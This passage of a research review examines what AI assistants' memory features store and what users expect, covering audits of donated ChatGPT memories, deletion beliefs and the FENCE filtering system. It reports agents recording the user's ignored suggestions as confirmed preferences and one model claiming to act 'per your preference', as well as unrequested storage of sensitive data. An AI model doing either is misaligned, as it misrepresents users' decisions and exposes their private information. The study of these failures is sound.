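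The four themes are therefore more useful as a catalog of possible beliefs than as a measure of what users believe in late 2026. Eighteen interviews were also too few to show how common each belief was, especially among older people or those with less education. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that users in Western countries may be more cautious about privacy, but leave this for later work to test.

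### Surprise at what was stored

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds about how they perceived its memory. Participants thought that, unlike people, ChatGPT did not forget and its memories carried no emotion. They also thought it remembered more accurately and in more detail than people do, and that both human memory and ChatGPT's memory helped to build relationships.

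Most participants nevertheless experienced what the researchers call negative expectancy violations after learning what ChatGPT remembered about them. An expectancy violation is a departure from what a person expected, and it can be welcome or unwelcome. The term comes from communication research, where Judee Burgoon developed the theory in the 1970s, at first to explain how people react when someone stands closer than they expect.

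Chen and colleagues studied the difference between what people thought ChatGPT had remembered and what they learned it had remembered. "Negative" means that people disliked the discovery. The term therefore combines a failed prediction with a judgment, which are separate in the distinction between predictive and normative expectations. An unwelcome surprise does not prove that storing the information was wrong. A user might object because an entry is false, because it is embarrassing, or because dozens of harmless remarks look different when listed together on one page.

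People who thought ChatGPT never forgets were still surprised by what it had kept. This may be because believing that machines have perfect memories doesn't help a user predict which of their own remarks the system selected, such as one about a quarrel with their sister. Some participants may also have decided that ChatGPT never forgets only after they saw what it had stored. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by asking people to write down what they think is in the store, then opening it with them and comparing.

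People who believe ChatGPT's memory is accurate have less reason to check it. But in interviews by Zhang and colleagues, one participant said that assistants could attach an answer to the wrong question, and that the participant's earlier questions about combustion had turned up in unrelated coursework. Another worried that the system would memorize a user's mistakes without questioning them.

Interviews like these also capture people's beliefs at only one moment. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) studied how a series of conversations becomes a relationship by having 24 people return for 10 sessions with an agent that had memory. A similar design could show whether people's beliefs about memory become more accurate with use or whether they keep being surprised.

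### Checking beliefs against a memory log

Most studies ask people about memory without checking their answers against what the system stored. Some ask how well people feel they understand the system's memory. In *What should AI forget?* (2026), for example, participants rate on a five-point scale whether the system's memory state was always clear to them. These ratings help compare designs, but a person can find a system clear and still be wrong about what it remembers.

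*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied Lita, a Japanese-language AI companion, and compared users' judgments of its claims about itself with its memory logs. Lita wrote to memory 839 times: 253 facts for long-term use, 402 observations about the user, and 184 entries in a narrative about itself. The designers meant the observations and the narrative to develop over time. When a new entry resembled an old one, the system was supposed to treat it as further evidence and become more confident.

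This never happened, because of a programming error. To decide whether two entries were related, the software split each one at its spaces and looked for at least three words in common. In English, "user likes jazz piano" and "user plays jazz piano" would have counted as related. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as a single word, and no two entries could share three. All 586 observations and narrative entries stayed at their starting confidence of 0.3, and the system flagged no contradictions. The long-term facts worked as intended. They all persisted, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once.

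The users' judgments fitted this record fairly well. They accepted that Lita could recall things, gave a middling rating to its claim to understand their interests, and did not endorse its claim that they had changed it. This suggests that people can learn something about a memory system from how it behaves, though the match could be a coincidence. Many people would doubt a program's claim that they had changed it, even if its software worked, and the logs cannot rule out that Lita came to understand its users in some other way. Recall is also the easiest of the three claims to judge, because a user can hear a fact come back. Users get no such evidence about stored facts that don't come up in conversation, and these are the facts most likely to surprise them later.

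### What people expect deletion to do

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, of 211 adults in the United Kingdom who used a chatbot at least once a month, about what happens when they delete their chats. Participants saw mock-ups of a fictional chatbot's settings and chose when, if ever, each result of deleting their chat history would occur. The table leaves out those who answered in weeks, months or years.

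| Expected result of deleting all chats | Immediately | Within days | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| I lose access to them | 90.0% | 5.7% | 0% |
| The company permanently deletes them | 76.4% | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| The model loses the patterns it learned from them | 31.8% | 11.4% | 47.4% |

More than three-quarters expected deleted chats to be permanently erased at once, whereas OpenAI normally kept them for 30 days. Over 40% expected that within days the model would lose what it had learned. Malki and colleagues explain that this doesn't happen, because the only way to be sure of removing one person's data is to retrain the model from scratch, which no company can afford to do for every request. Techniques for making a model unlearn specific data exist, but no one has applied them widely to commercial chatbots.

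People made a similar mistake about opting out of training. Just over half (54%) correctly said that it would keep their data out of future training but not affect past training. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and the other 10% thought the setting would have no effect.

The answers also depended on how the researchers worded the question. When participants read a scenario in which information stays in a model after someone deletes the original, 98% thought it was possible. Yet more than half expected the mock-up's delete button to remove the learned patterns sooner or later, so at least half of the sample must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, because something can be possible in general and not happen with a particular product. But they suggest that many people have no settled idea of how deletion works and infer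 it from what they see in the product, so a button marked "Delete all chats" can lead them to expect that everything will be deleted.

These beliefs matter because deleting chats was the most common protective step in the survey. About 31% had done it, while only 7% had opted out of training. Some participants who were cynical about technology companies guarded what they typed, while others gave up because they thought their data was already all over the internet. A designer therefore cannot predict from a person's distrust of a company whether that person will take precautions.

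The survey did not cover memory features, so its evidence about them is indirect. Memory makes deletion harder to understand because the same fact can be stored in two places. A saved memory in ChatGPT remains after the user deletes the chat it came from, and past chats still mention the fact after the user deletes the memory. A user who expects a single deletion to remove the fact completely could therefore be wrong.

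### When the assistant forgets

Many users complain instead that the assistant remembers too little. Participants interviewed by Zhang and colleagues liked not having to enter everything again for a long assignment, and one wanted an assistant to remember what they had confided in it. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of chatbots that people set up for comfort, six participants hoped for a full record of their conversations to give later ones more depth. But another participant, after venting negative feelings, did not want similar topics to come up next time.

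For *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, a student thesis at Leiden University, Danisan interviewed 12 users of ChatGPT and the role-play service Character.AI about moments when a chatbot forgot something they had told it about themselves. The thesis treats these moments as disruptions that users must get past to keep talking. In *Before Bringing It Up*, one companion user said, "If he can remember on his own, I feel more immersed." Another participant, who used the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek, reported bad experiences with memory every three or four days.

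Advertising can also lead people to expect memory that a product doesn't have. *Beyond the Hype* (Joy, Sheehan and Ammari, 2026) reports on interviews with nine early buyers of AI assistants in 2024. Most owned the Rabbit R1, a handheld device whose maker promised it would learn from how people used their apps. One owner had expected to ask for a pizza and have the device choose it based on his past orders. Another concluded that it couldn't learn this way at all. The buyers were unsure what kind of thing these assistants were, and therefore what to expect them to remember. All nine were men who had sought out new gadgets, so their hopes were probably higher than most people's, but few users of any assistant learn about its memory from a help page.

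An assistant's failure to recall something can also mislead users about what it has stored. If a chatbot fails to recall the name of someone's sister, the user may reasonably conclude that it keeps nothing between chats. But the name may still be stored, and the system may have failed to retrieve it that day. The user may then talk more freely because of this false belief.

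## What assistants store without being asked

People can download their ChatGPT history and donate it to researchers, who can then see what the system saved instead of relying on what users think it saved. Three audits from 2026 used donated histories, and all found that ChatGPT wrote nearly every memory without a request. The researchers did not ask the donors whether they had expected the entries or minded them, so it would take further argument to show that ChatGPT broke anyone's expectations.

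### Three audits, two groups of people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* relied on a European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The users requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The audit covers 80 of them, about 63% from Europe and 34% from the United States.

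The researchers found saved memories by searching the chats for "bio", the internal tool ChatGPT used to save them. Whenever the tool's output showed an update, they recorded the text ChatGPT had sent to the tool and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 participants and none from the other 15. The count covers every save in the chat record, so it may include entries that users later deleted.

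Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analyzed a much larger set of 12,112 entries from 766 users. The third audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026), looked for health information in 179,057 conversations and in the memories made from them.

The two larger audits use the same donations, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The donations, described in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT*, consist of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks. The health audit started from the same totals, and both audits found memories for 766 users. Their entry counts differ because the health audit combined all the entries from one conversation into a single record. The Prolific participants came from a different site and mostly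 from other countries, so the evidence comes from two separate samples.

| | *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* | Garimella | *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with memories | 65 | 766 | The same 766 |
| Recruited through | Prolific | Clickworker | Clickworker |
| What the audit counted | 2,050 entries | 12,112 entries | 7,051 records, one per conversation |
| Model that labeled the content | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
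| Share the user requested | 4.1% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

All three audits describe ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, not the newer summary. According to the health audit, the file users can now download appears to no longer contain memory entries, so others may be unable to repeat the method on the current system. Its researchers also found no memory field when they exported their own data from Claude and Gemini. Researchers have used invented users to look for stored information that these files and lists do not show.

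### How often users asked

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* counted a write as requested if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 writes met this test. These requests came from 25 of the 65 participants, so most people with stored memories had never asked for one.

A keyword search is a crude test because it would miss "from now on, answer in French" and might count "save this as a table". The researchers also list only English phrases, although 30 of the 65 participants wrote mostly in other languages. The health audit searched for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for typing errors. Its result was nearly the same, at 4.6%.

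Garimella found that users had requested 0.6% of the entries in the same donations, about an eighth of the health audit's figure. The post does not explain how GPT-5 classified entries as requested or not, which would be hard to tell from the entry alone. The share therefore depends heavily on the method, but by every estimate ChatGPT wrote at least 95% of entries without being asked.

Users could easily have expected ChatGPT to save only what they asked it to. When OpenAI extended memory to past chats in April 2025, it described saved memories as things "you've asked it to remember", although its launch post had said that ChatGPT could also pick up details itself. Tom's Guide wrote in 2026 that the old list had mostly held what users explicitly told ChatGPT to remember. Anyone who relied on either description would have been wrong about how nearly every entry came to be saved.

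### What the entries contain

About 65% of the entries in Garimella's analysis contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. One entry was about a user building an app with React, a set of tools for making web pages, and another was about a user learning intermediate Mandarin. Names appeared in 14.6% of entries and locations in 4.2%, including 29 entries with a postcode or an address.

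For the European and American sample, the researchers gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and asked it to label each entry. It labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data from the law's special categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Among participants with memories, 54% had at least one special-category entry and 35% had one about their health. However, the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average. The 28% figure also depends on a narrow reading of the law, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Read literally, that definition might cover almost everything in a list of facts about one account holder.

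The same audit found psychological information in 52% of entries, but that figure includes ordinary preferences and goals. The audit used seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Desires, the category that covers preferences and goals, was by far the largest and appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. "User wants concise replies" could count as a desire. Emotions appeared in 153 entries, about 7% of the total. One of the audit's examples records that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another describes a fear of failure in career decisions. Users may have stated such feelings outright, so the 52% doesn't measure how much ChatGPT inferred.

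The health audit needs a similar correction. Its model assigned a health category to 41% of memory records but gave 82% of all records the lowest risk score, which was meant for records with no personal health data. Most of this mismatch comes from one category, which covers details such as age, gender and occupation and made up 62% of the health-labeled records. Symptoms, stigmatized conditions, named clinics or doctors, and patient identifiers together account for about 7% of all records.

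The counts in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* do not support its conclusion that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic details. About 3.6% of both conversations and memory records received one of the two highest risk scores. Among items with a health label, stigmatized conditions made up 8% in conversations but 5% in memory, and symptoms made up 16% in conversations but 4% in memory. The paper also gives examples of passing complaints that became lasting traits, such as an entry about a persistent dry cough, but it omits the messages that led to them, so readers can't check what ChatGPT changed.

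One donated exchange in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* does allow that check. A woman asked whether she might have diabetes and gave her age, her weight category, a high blood sugar reading and several symptoms, including burning feet. ChatGPT saved nearly all of this. The entry was accurate and noted that she considered herself overweight and not obese. But it listed the symptoms as experienced "recently", with no date, so ChatGPT could treat old symptoms as current in a later conversation.

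### Sensitive entries and OpenAI's policy

OpenAI also designed its memory feature not to save data such as passwords and passport numbers, according to Fortune (2024).

Garimella found 84 entries (0.7% of the total), belonging to 46 users, that this policy should have kept out. Some concerned addiction, domestic violence, immigration status or a mental-health crisis. One of the 23 that GPT-5 labeled as medical records listed six drugs, most with their doses. An entry in Portuguese recorded missed mortgage payments and the threat of losing the home.

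Six entries concerned passwords. Most only described how a user's login system worked, but two contained real credentials. One was the username and password for a student's database homework. The other was an access token for Mixpanel, a service that tracks how people use a website or app. Garimella warns that the token would let anyone into that account's data. In both cases, the user had typed the details to get help with a technical problem.

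It's harder to say how many of the 84 broke OpenAI's policy, which allowed sensitive details to be stored if the user asked. Garimella does not report how many of these users asked, though requests were rare overall. He also describes the post as a first pass that took a few hours and may contain errors. But 84 is probably too low a count of sensitive entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used the GDPR's broader special categories and found a share ten times as high, in a different group of users.

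On 23 January 2026, OpenAI still said on its help page that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. It now warns that such information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". Users who read the warning will be less surprised when ChatGPT stores a diagnosis, but the warning doesn't make storing it any more acceptable.

OpenAI's original promise covered the user's own details, but Garimella also found 703 entries, from more than a quarter of the users, that identified someone else. The entries included children's names and ages, what coworkers thought of the user, and how former partners had behaved. These people cannot ask for an entry to be deleted because they have no way of knowing it exists.

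### How closely entries match what users said

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appear somewhere in the user's history. It reports this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what the user said, which is a different claim. The average fell to 47% when the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. The full history is longer, so it will contain more of a memory's words by chance. It also included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written, so a mistaken memory could make a later one look well supported.

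In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. Two researchers checked 50 of its ratings and agreed with about 94% of them.

| GPT-4o's rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarized | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

So about one entry in eleven lacked good support, although some of those were probably correct. For example, one user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The judge could not see the file, so it rated the entry as unsupported. ChatGPT's list was a fairly accurate record of what people had typed, so a user who objects to an entry is more likely to be objecting to something true than to a mistake.

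### Four kinds of write

Sorting stored entries by what the user did to prompt them makes it easier to judge which ones break expectations. The user may have asked the assistant to store something or mentioned it in passing, or the assistant may have inferred it or wrongly recorded it as fact.

A requested write follows an instruction, such as "remember that I'm vegetarian".

A saved fact is volunteered in passing when the user states it for some other purpose and the system saves it unprompted. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* includes a screenshot in which ChatGPT saved a user's preference after they typed "I prefer work life balance". The symptoms of the woman who asked about diabetes also count, because she needed to describe them to get an answer.

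An inferred write stores something the user didn't state. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Another wanted cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that they wanted to improve their energy levels by changing their diet. Both guesses are reasonable, but someone might ask for bands like Nirvana to make a playlist for somebody else.

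An assistant wrongly promotes a memory to fact when it records something as settled that the user never decided or confirmed. The clearest cases start with the assistant's own suggestions.

### Suggestions the user never accepted

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, an October study by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested what happens to such suggestions. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In one, the user mentions an invitation, and the assistant says that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version of this scenario, the user agrees to make this the default. In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a coworker invites the user to a birthday party. An assistant that had kept track of whether the user agreed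 would accept in the first version and ask the user in the second.

The researchers ran these histories through two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models, and inspected what the agents stored. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100% of the time. These percentages exclude ignored proposals that the agents never stored, so they must be multiplied by the reported storage rates to get the share of all ignored proposals that ended up as apparent facts.

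| Agent and model | Ignored proposals it stored | Of those, recorded as confirmed | Share of all ignored proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | About 63% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | About 40% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | About 19% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 29% |

OpenJarvis stored ignored proposals about as often as accepted ones. This may be because it extracts facts after each turn, before the user can reply to the latest proposal.

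In a separate test of LangMem, a memory system for agents, the assistant had suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem stored "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions". When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models tested followed this supposed preference without checking. One told the user it had chosen the edition "per your preference".

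Some systems make this error much less often than others. In a smaller test with 40 scenarios, LangMem turned 77% of the ignored proposals it kept into general preferences, compared with 10% for Mem0 and 2% for MemOS. But a system that required explicit agreement would miss many arrangements that users were happy with, at least for the task at hand. Chen and colleagues also examined 395 proposals in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly accepted only 7% of the proposals, went along with 41% without saying so, and ignored 24%.

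The main experiment used invented histories, and each scenario contained a proposal that the agent could misread, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT or Claude makes this mistake with real users. The 4% of ChatGPT entries that GPT-4o rated as unsupported or contradicted could include some of these mistakes, but no one has checked how many began as the assistant's own suggestions.

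### Which expectation each kind breaks

The table applies the distinction between predictive and normative expectations. Its verdicts come from argument, since the audits did not ask users.

| Kind of write | Example | Did the user expect it? | Would the user think it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | "Remember that I'm vegetarian" | Yes | Usually |
| Volunteered in passing, harmless | Is building an app with React | Depends on what they believe about memory | Usually |
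| Volunteered in passing, sensitive | Symptoms that might mean diabetes | Often not | Often not |
| Inferred | "User likes Nirvana." | Often not | Depends on the subject and whether it's true |
| Wrongly promoted to fact | A preference for author-read audiobooks | No | No |

Requested writes normally break neither expectation. They can still break a norm when the user asks the assistant to keep another person's secret.

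When an assistant stores a fact mentioned in passing, the user's surprise depends mostly on who they are, but whether storing it was acceptable depends mostly on the fact. Someone who believes that memory ends when the chat closes will be equally surprised by the React entry and the diabetes entry, but has reason to object only to the diabetes entry. Memory notices only partly correct such beliefs. When the health audit's researchers tried ChatGPT themselves, it did not show "memory updated" every time it saved something.

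An inference is harder to foresee than a stated fact because the user would have to guess both that the system will save something and what it will conclude. A wrong inference about someone's taste in music does little harm. But if someone asks about the side effects of an HIV drug and the system records that they have HIV, it breaks a norm whether or not the inference is right. The entry either reveals something the user chose not to say or attributes a serious illness to someone who doesn't have it.

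When an assistant wrongly stores its own suggestion as the user's preference, it breaks both expectations, even if the subject is trivial. Few people would predict that changing the subject counts as agreement. The norm is broken mainly because the system has recorded a decision in the user's name that the user did not make, and an agent may later act on it. Privacy is a lesser concern, since the user disclosed nothing about audiobooks, and contextual integrity is of little help in judging a preference that the assistant made up.

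### The case for unrequested writes

The main argument for letting an assistant save memories unprompted is that people benefit from them but rarely ask for them. In one example from OpenAI, a coffee shop owner doesn't have to mention the business again when asking for a social media post about a new location. In another example, ChatGPT remembers that a user's toddler loves jellyfish and puts one on her birthday card. Neither user would be likely to say "remember that", because people seldom know in advance which details will be useful.

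The audits support this argument. The 65 people with memories in the European and American sample had about 32 entries each, but would have had about one each if ChatGPT had saved only what they asked it to. They might have asked more often if that had been the only way to create a memory, but many would probably have had an empty list and kept repeating themselves. Most entries in Garimella's analysis were mundane, so requiring a request for every entry would mainly have blocked harmless ones.

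Sensitive information can be useful too. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a user who asked which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. A system that never kept health information would not have recommended the fifth vaccination.

But an entry is often just as useful without its most revealing part. The student with the database homework needed ChatGPT to read the password once, and keeping it gave the student almost nothing. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes a tool that rewrites questions to reveal less before the user sends them. It turned "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with about 36 questions, the researchers judged that around nine in ten of the rewritten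 versions still got a useful answer. But rewriting can make a question too vague. The model declined to answer one version of the woman's diabetes question and told her to see a doctor.

Harmless entries can also become revealing when combined. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP and whose wife, Maria, is pregnant with their second child. Someone who had all three facts could probably find the user with a couple of searches on LinkedIn. Among the 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83% as having a medium risk of identification and 2.3% as having a high risk. Nobody tested these estimates by trying to identify the users. They are still a reason to assess entries together as well as individually, since a system deciding whether to save a remark judges it only on its own.

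## What people want kept out of memory

Audits of donated chats show what ChatGPT stored, but not which entries users would have wanted left out. For *What should AI forget?*, published in October 2026, Eryue Xu and colleagues asked people what they had told an assistant and later wished it would forget. They sorted the answers into 15 categories, then built a system called FENCE that turns the categories into standing rules, which users set in advance to specify what kinds of information an assistant may store.

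### 179 incidents

Xu and colleagues used Prolific to recruit people in the United States who had used an AI assistant for at least a month and had wanted it to forget something. The researchers wanted real episodes instead of guesses about what might be sensitive, so they asked each person to describe one incident, with the option of adding two more. Participants explained what they had been doing, what they had disclosed, when they changed their mind and what worried them. The researchers told them not to repeat the sensitive message, and disabled copying and pasting to discourage answers written by AI. After discarding eight responses that described nothing useful, they had 179 incidents from 146 people.

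Some of these people had shared the information deliberately, because they couldn't get advice about a relationship, a legal problem or their sexual health without it. Others had said more than they meant to while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Participants often didn't know whether the assistant had stored what they had said. Some tried to delete it but struggled to search a long list of memories, while others did nothing because they didn't know what would work.

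The survey can't show how common any of these wishes are, and the researchers don't publish a count for each category. They included only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many users feel that way. Participants could also report different numbers of incidents, so someone with three money worries would have counted three times under finances.

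The survey is better evidence about what kinds of information belong on the list. No new category appeared after the first 96 people, so the researchers recruited another 50 to look for gaps, and the existing categories covered their incidents too. But the survey took six minutes on average and captured what people could recall and already regretted, so it would miss an entry that seems harmless now but causes trouble later.

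### Fifteen categories

The researchers kept the categories in one flat list so that users wouldn't have to work through a hierarchy. The table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and records | Identifying information; finances; legal and administrative proceedings | A home address, debt, a custody case |
| The body | Health; intimate body and sexual information | A diagnosis, fertility |
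| Other people | Romantic relationships; family and close relations; risky interpersonal relationships | A breakup, a child, conflict with a roommate |
| Feelings and painful events | Emotional vulnerability; negative self-image; adverse events and trauma | Loneliness, feeling unattractive, a bereavement |
| Reputation | Professional identity and career-sensitive information; stigmatized or taboo activities | A job search, drug use |
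| Background and beliefs | Cultural and ethnic background; ideological beliefs | Migration background, party preference |

Legal lists of sensitive data cover only some of what people want kept out of memory. The European Commission names eight types of data that get special protection under the GDPR, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, also counts financial information, precise location, immigration status and government ID numbers as sensitive. Its list includes the contents of private messages too, except those directed to the business itself. That exception would seem to cover chats with an assistant.

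Neither list mentions loneliness, feeling like a failure or falling out with a roommate. Legal lists mostly name facts that an employer, an insurer or a government could use against someone. Some people in the survey worried instead that the assistant would use what they had told it again, and others disliked that it was still stored. One person who later tried FENCE thought of some emotional disclosures as diary entries, which they were happy to share at the time but didn't want the assistant to bring up later.

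Even a longer list of subjects isn't enough to decide what to store. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who is comfortable with an assistant remembering that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for a new job while still employed. Both facts are about work, but a norm against storing them applies only to the job search, because it could damage the user's career if their employer learned of it.

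Sensitivity may not be the most common reason for objecting. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences that a model had drawn about them from their chat histories. The researchers' software produced these inferences, so they were not entries from ChatGPT's memory. Participants rated their comfort with the 215 inferences at 4.0 out of 5 on average, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

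Participants often objected to inferences they considered correct. Twelve described what the researchers call context collapse, in which information from one part of a person's life turns up in a tool they use for another. Nine couldn't see why the system needed the information, and only five objected that the content was sensitive. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or feelings. A rule excluding those categories could help that person, but it would not help another participant, who agreed with an inference about how she planned things yet couldn't see why the system needed it.

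The same ratings help show how predictive and normative expectations interact. Inferences that people found neither surprising nor intrusive averaged 4.82 for comfort. Those they found intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, and those they found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74. Expecting an intrusive inference apparently made people more comfortable with it, but still less comfortable than they were with one that wasn't intrusive. The two lower averages come from only 12 and 23 inferences.

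### How FENCE works

FENCE is short for Filtered Entry of Sensitive Conversation to Memory. During setup, the user sees the 15 categories, each with an icon and a short example. All 15 are selected for protection by default, and the user deselects any that the assistant may remember. A second screen explains what will happen to protected and ordinary chats. The user can change the selection later.

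From then on, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each message and decides which categories it fits. The whole conversation is always in one of three states, and FENCE changes that state if a message fits a category the user has protected.

| State | Can the chat enter memory? | Does it stay in the chat history? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing (FENCE applies this automatically) | No | For 24 hours, or up to a week if the user chooses; then FENCE deletes it |
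| Protected | No | Yes |
| Normal | Yes | Yes |

In the researchers' example, a user writes about a recent breakup and asks whether to seek medical help. FENCE detects emotional vulnerability, a romantic relationship and health, and makes the chat a vanishing one. A banner above the message box names the three categories, and the user can open it to switch the chat to protected or normal. The assistant still has the whole conversation in its context window, so its answer can take the breakup into account.

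FENCE controls what enters memory but not what the provider sees. Qwen runs locally, but the conversation still goes to Google's Gemini, which writes the replies. Xu and colleagues' design does not cover training, access by the provider's staff or data breaches. FENCE is meant to stop the assistant from storing or reusing a disclosure, and to stop other people who get into the account from reading it.

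That last aim explains why the default state deletes the chat as well as keeping it out of memory. People who share an account may worry more about a partner scrolling through the history than about what the assistant will remember. For everyone else, losing the chat is a serious drawback in a memory setting. A user who overlooked the banner could look for the advice they got on a tax dispute two days earlier and find it gone.

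### Whether a model can apply the categories

How well the rules work depends on how well the model applies them, so Xu and colleagues assembled 1,300 messages to test this. For each category, they used 50 invented messages and 20 from public collections of real chats, and they added 250 messages that weren't sensitive. Three researchers judged whether each message fitted each category, and the majority view on each of the 19,500 decisions counted as the right answer.

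The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages two rates: recall, the share of true cases that a model flags, and the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Only about one decision in ten was a true case, so a model that never flagged anything would be right about 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of just .5. Precision is the share of a model's flags that were correct.

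| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy where the researchers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .944 | .944 | .664 | .660 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .935 | .931 | .644 | .664 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (can run locally) | .886 | .817 | .682 | .700 |
| Gemma 3 4B (can run locally) | .838 | .796 | .439 | .635 |

Qwen, the model that FENCE uses, missed about 18% of the true cases, and nearly a third of its flags were wrong. These rates are for single categories, so users might see different ones. The message about the breakup fits three categories, and if the user protects all three, FENCE needs to detect only one of them. It should therefore miss less than 18% of disclosures. But false alarms also add up over a long chat, because one wrong flag removes the whole chat from memory. The test also contained about four sensitive messages for every harmless one. Everyday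 use probably has a much smaller share of sensitive messages, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

The three researchers disagreed on about 7% of the decisions, and all four models did much worse on these. In one case, the researchers disagreed about whether a severe workplace injury counted as a traumatic event. A more capable model won't solve this problem, since there is no agreed answer. The labels also record whether a message fits a category, not whether the person who wrote it would want it kept out of memory.

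### FENCE compared with an ordinary memory page

Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version with ordinary memory controls, in varying order, during video calls of about an hour. Participants' real secrets would have been awkward to use because they only half remembered them, so the researchers wrote each person a fictional scenario based on an incident that person had reported, along with a message to send. In one scenario, a partner keeps canceling plans at the last minute. Both versions started with 12 saved memories and eight old chats, to resemble an account already in use. After participants sent the message, the researchers asked them to assume they didn't want the assistant to keep the information, and let them do whatever they thought appropriate.

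With the ordinary controls, only three of the 15 found the memory page unaided. Seven asked the assistant to forget or stop keeping the information, and two deleted the conversation. Asking is reasonable, since both Claude and ChatGPT accept such requests, but it didn't always reassure people. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then tested whether it had. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." The prototype was new to everyone, so people might find the memory page more easily in a product they use every day.

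Participants filled in the same questionnaire after each version. The table gives the median ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the four comparisons, and a value below .05 counts as statistically significant.

| Measure | Ordinary controls | FENCE | Number who rated FENCE better, the same, worse | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12, 2, 1 | .028 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 10, 3, 2 | .036 |
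| Usability (out of 7) | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10, 2, 3 | .038 |
| Mental effort (out of 9; lower is easier) | 4 | 3 | 7, 6, 2 | .288 |

Interpretability here means how well people felt they understood what the system would remember and why. It improved most clearly on why information was or wasn't saved. Mental effort did not fall significantly. Participants no longer had to watch what the system stored, but they had to choose categories and decide when to make exceptions.

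In interviews, participants most valued FENCE's timing. One liked that it acted "before it even gets to the memory", so they didn't have to wonder whether a deletion had worked. Another recalled rambling to an assistant late at night while half awake, when people are unlikely to manage their settings. The category names also helped some participants notice sensitive messages they might otherwise have overlooked.

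The experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the banner. FENCE's banner told people what the system was doing with a chat and why, whereas the ordinary version left them to find out for themselves. An ordinary memory system with a notice such as "saved: relationship problem" might have produced much of the same gain in interpretability. Testing a third version, with notices but no rules, would have shown how much the rules contributed.

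The ratings also measure only how clear participants found the system. Each participant received a message written around a disclosure they wanted protected, so they saw FENCE mainly in the situation it was built for. A single session with fifteen people can show that the idea appeals to users like them. All of them had already wanted an assistant to forget something, and nine had a postgraduate degree.

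### Blocking too much

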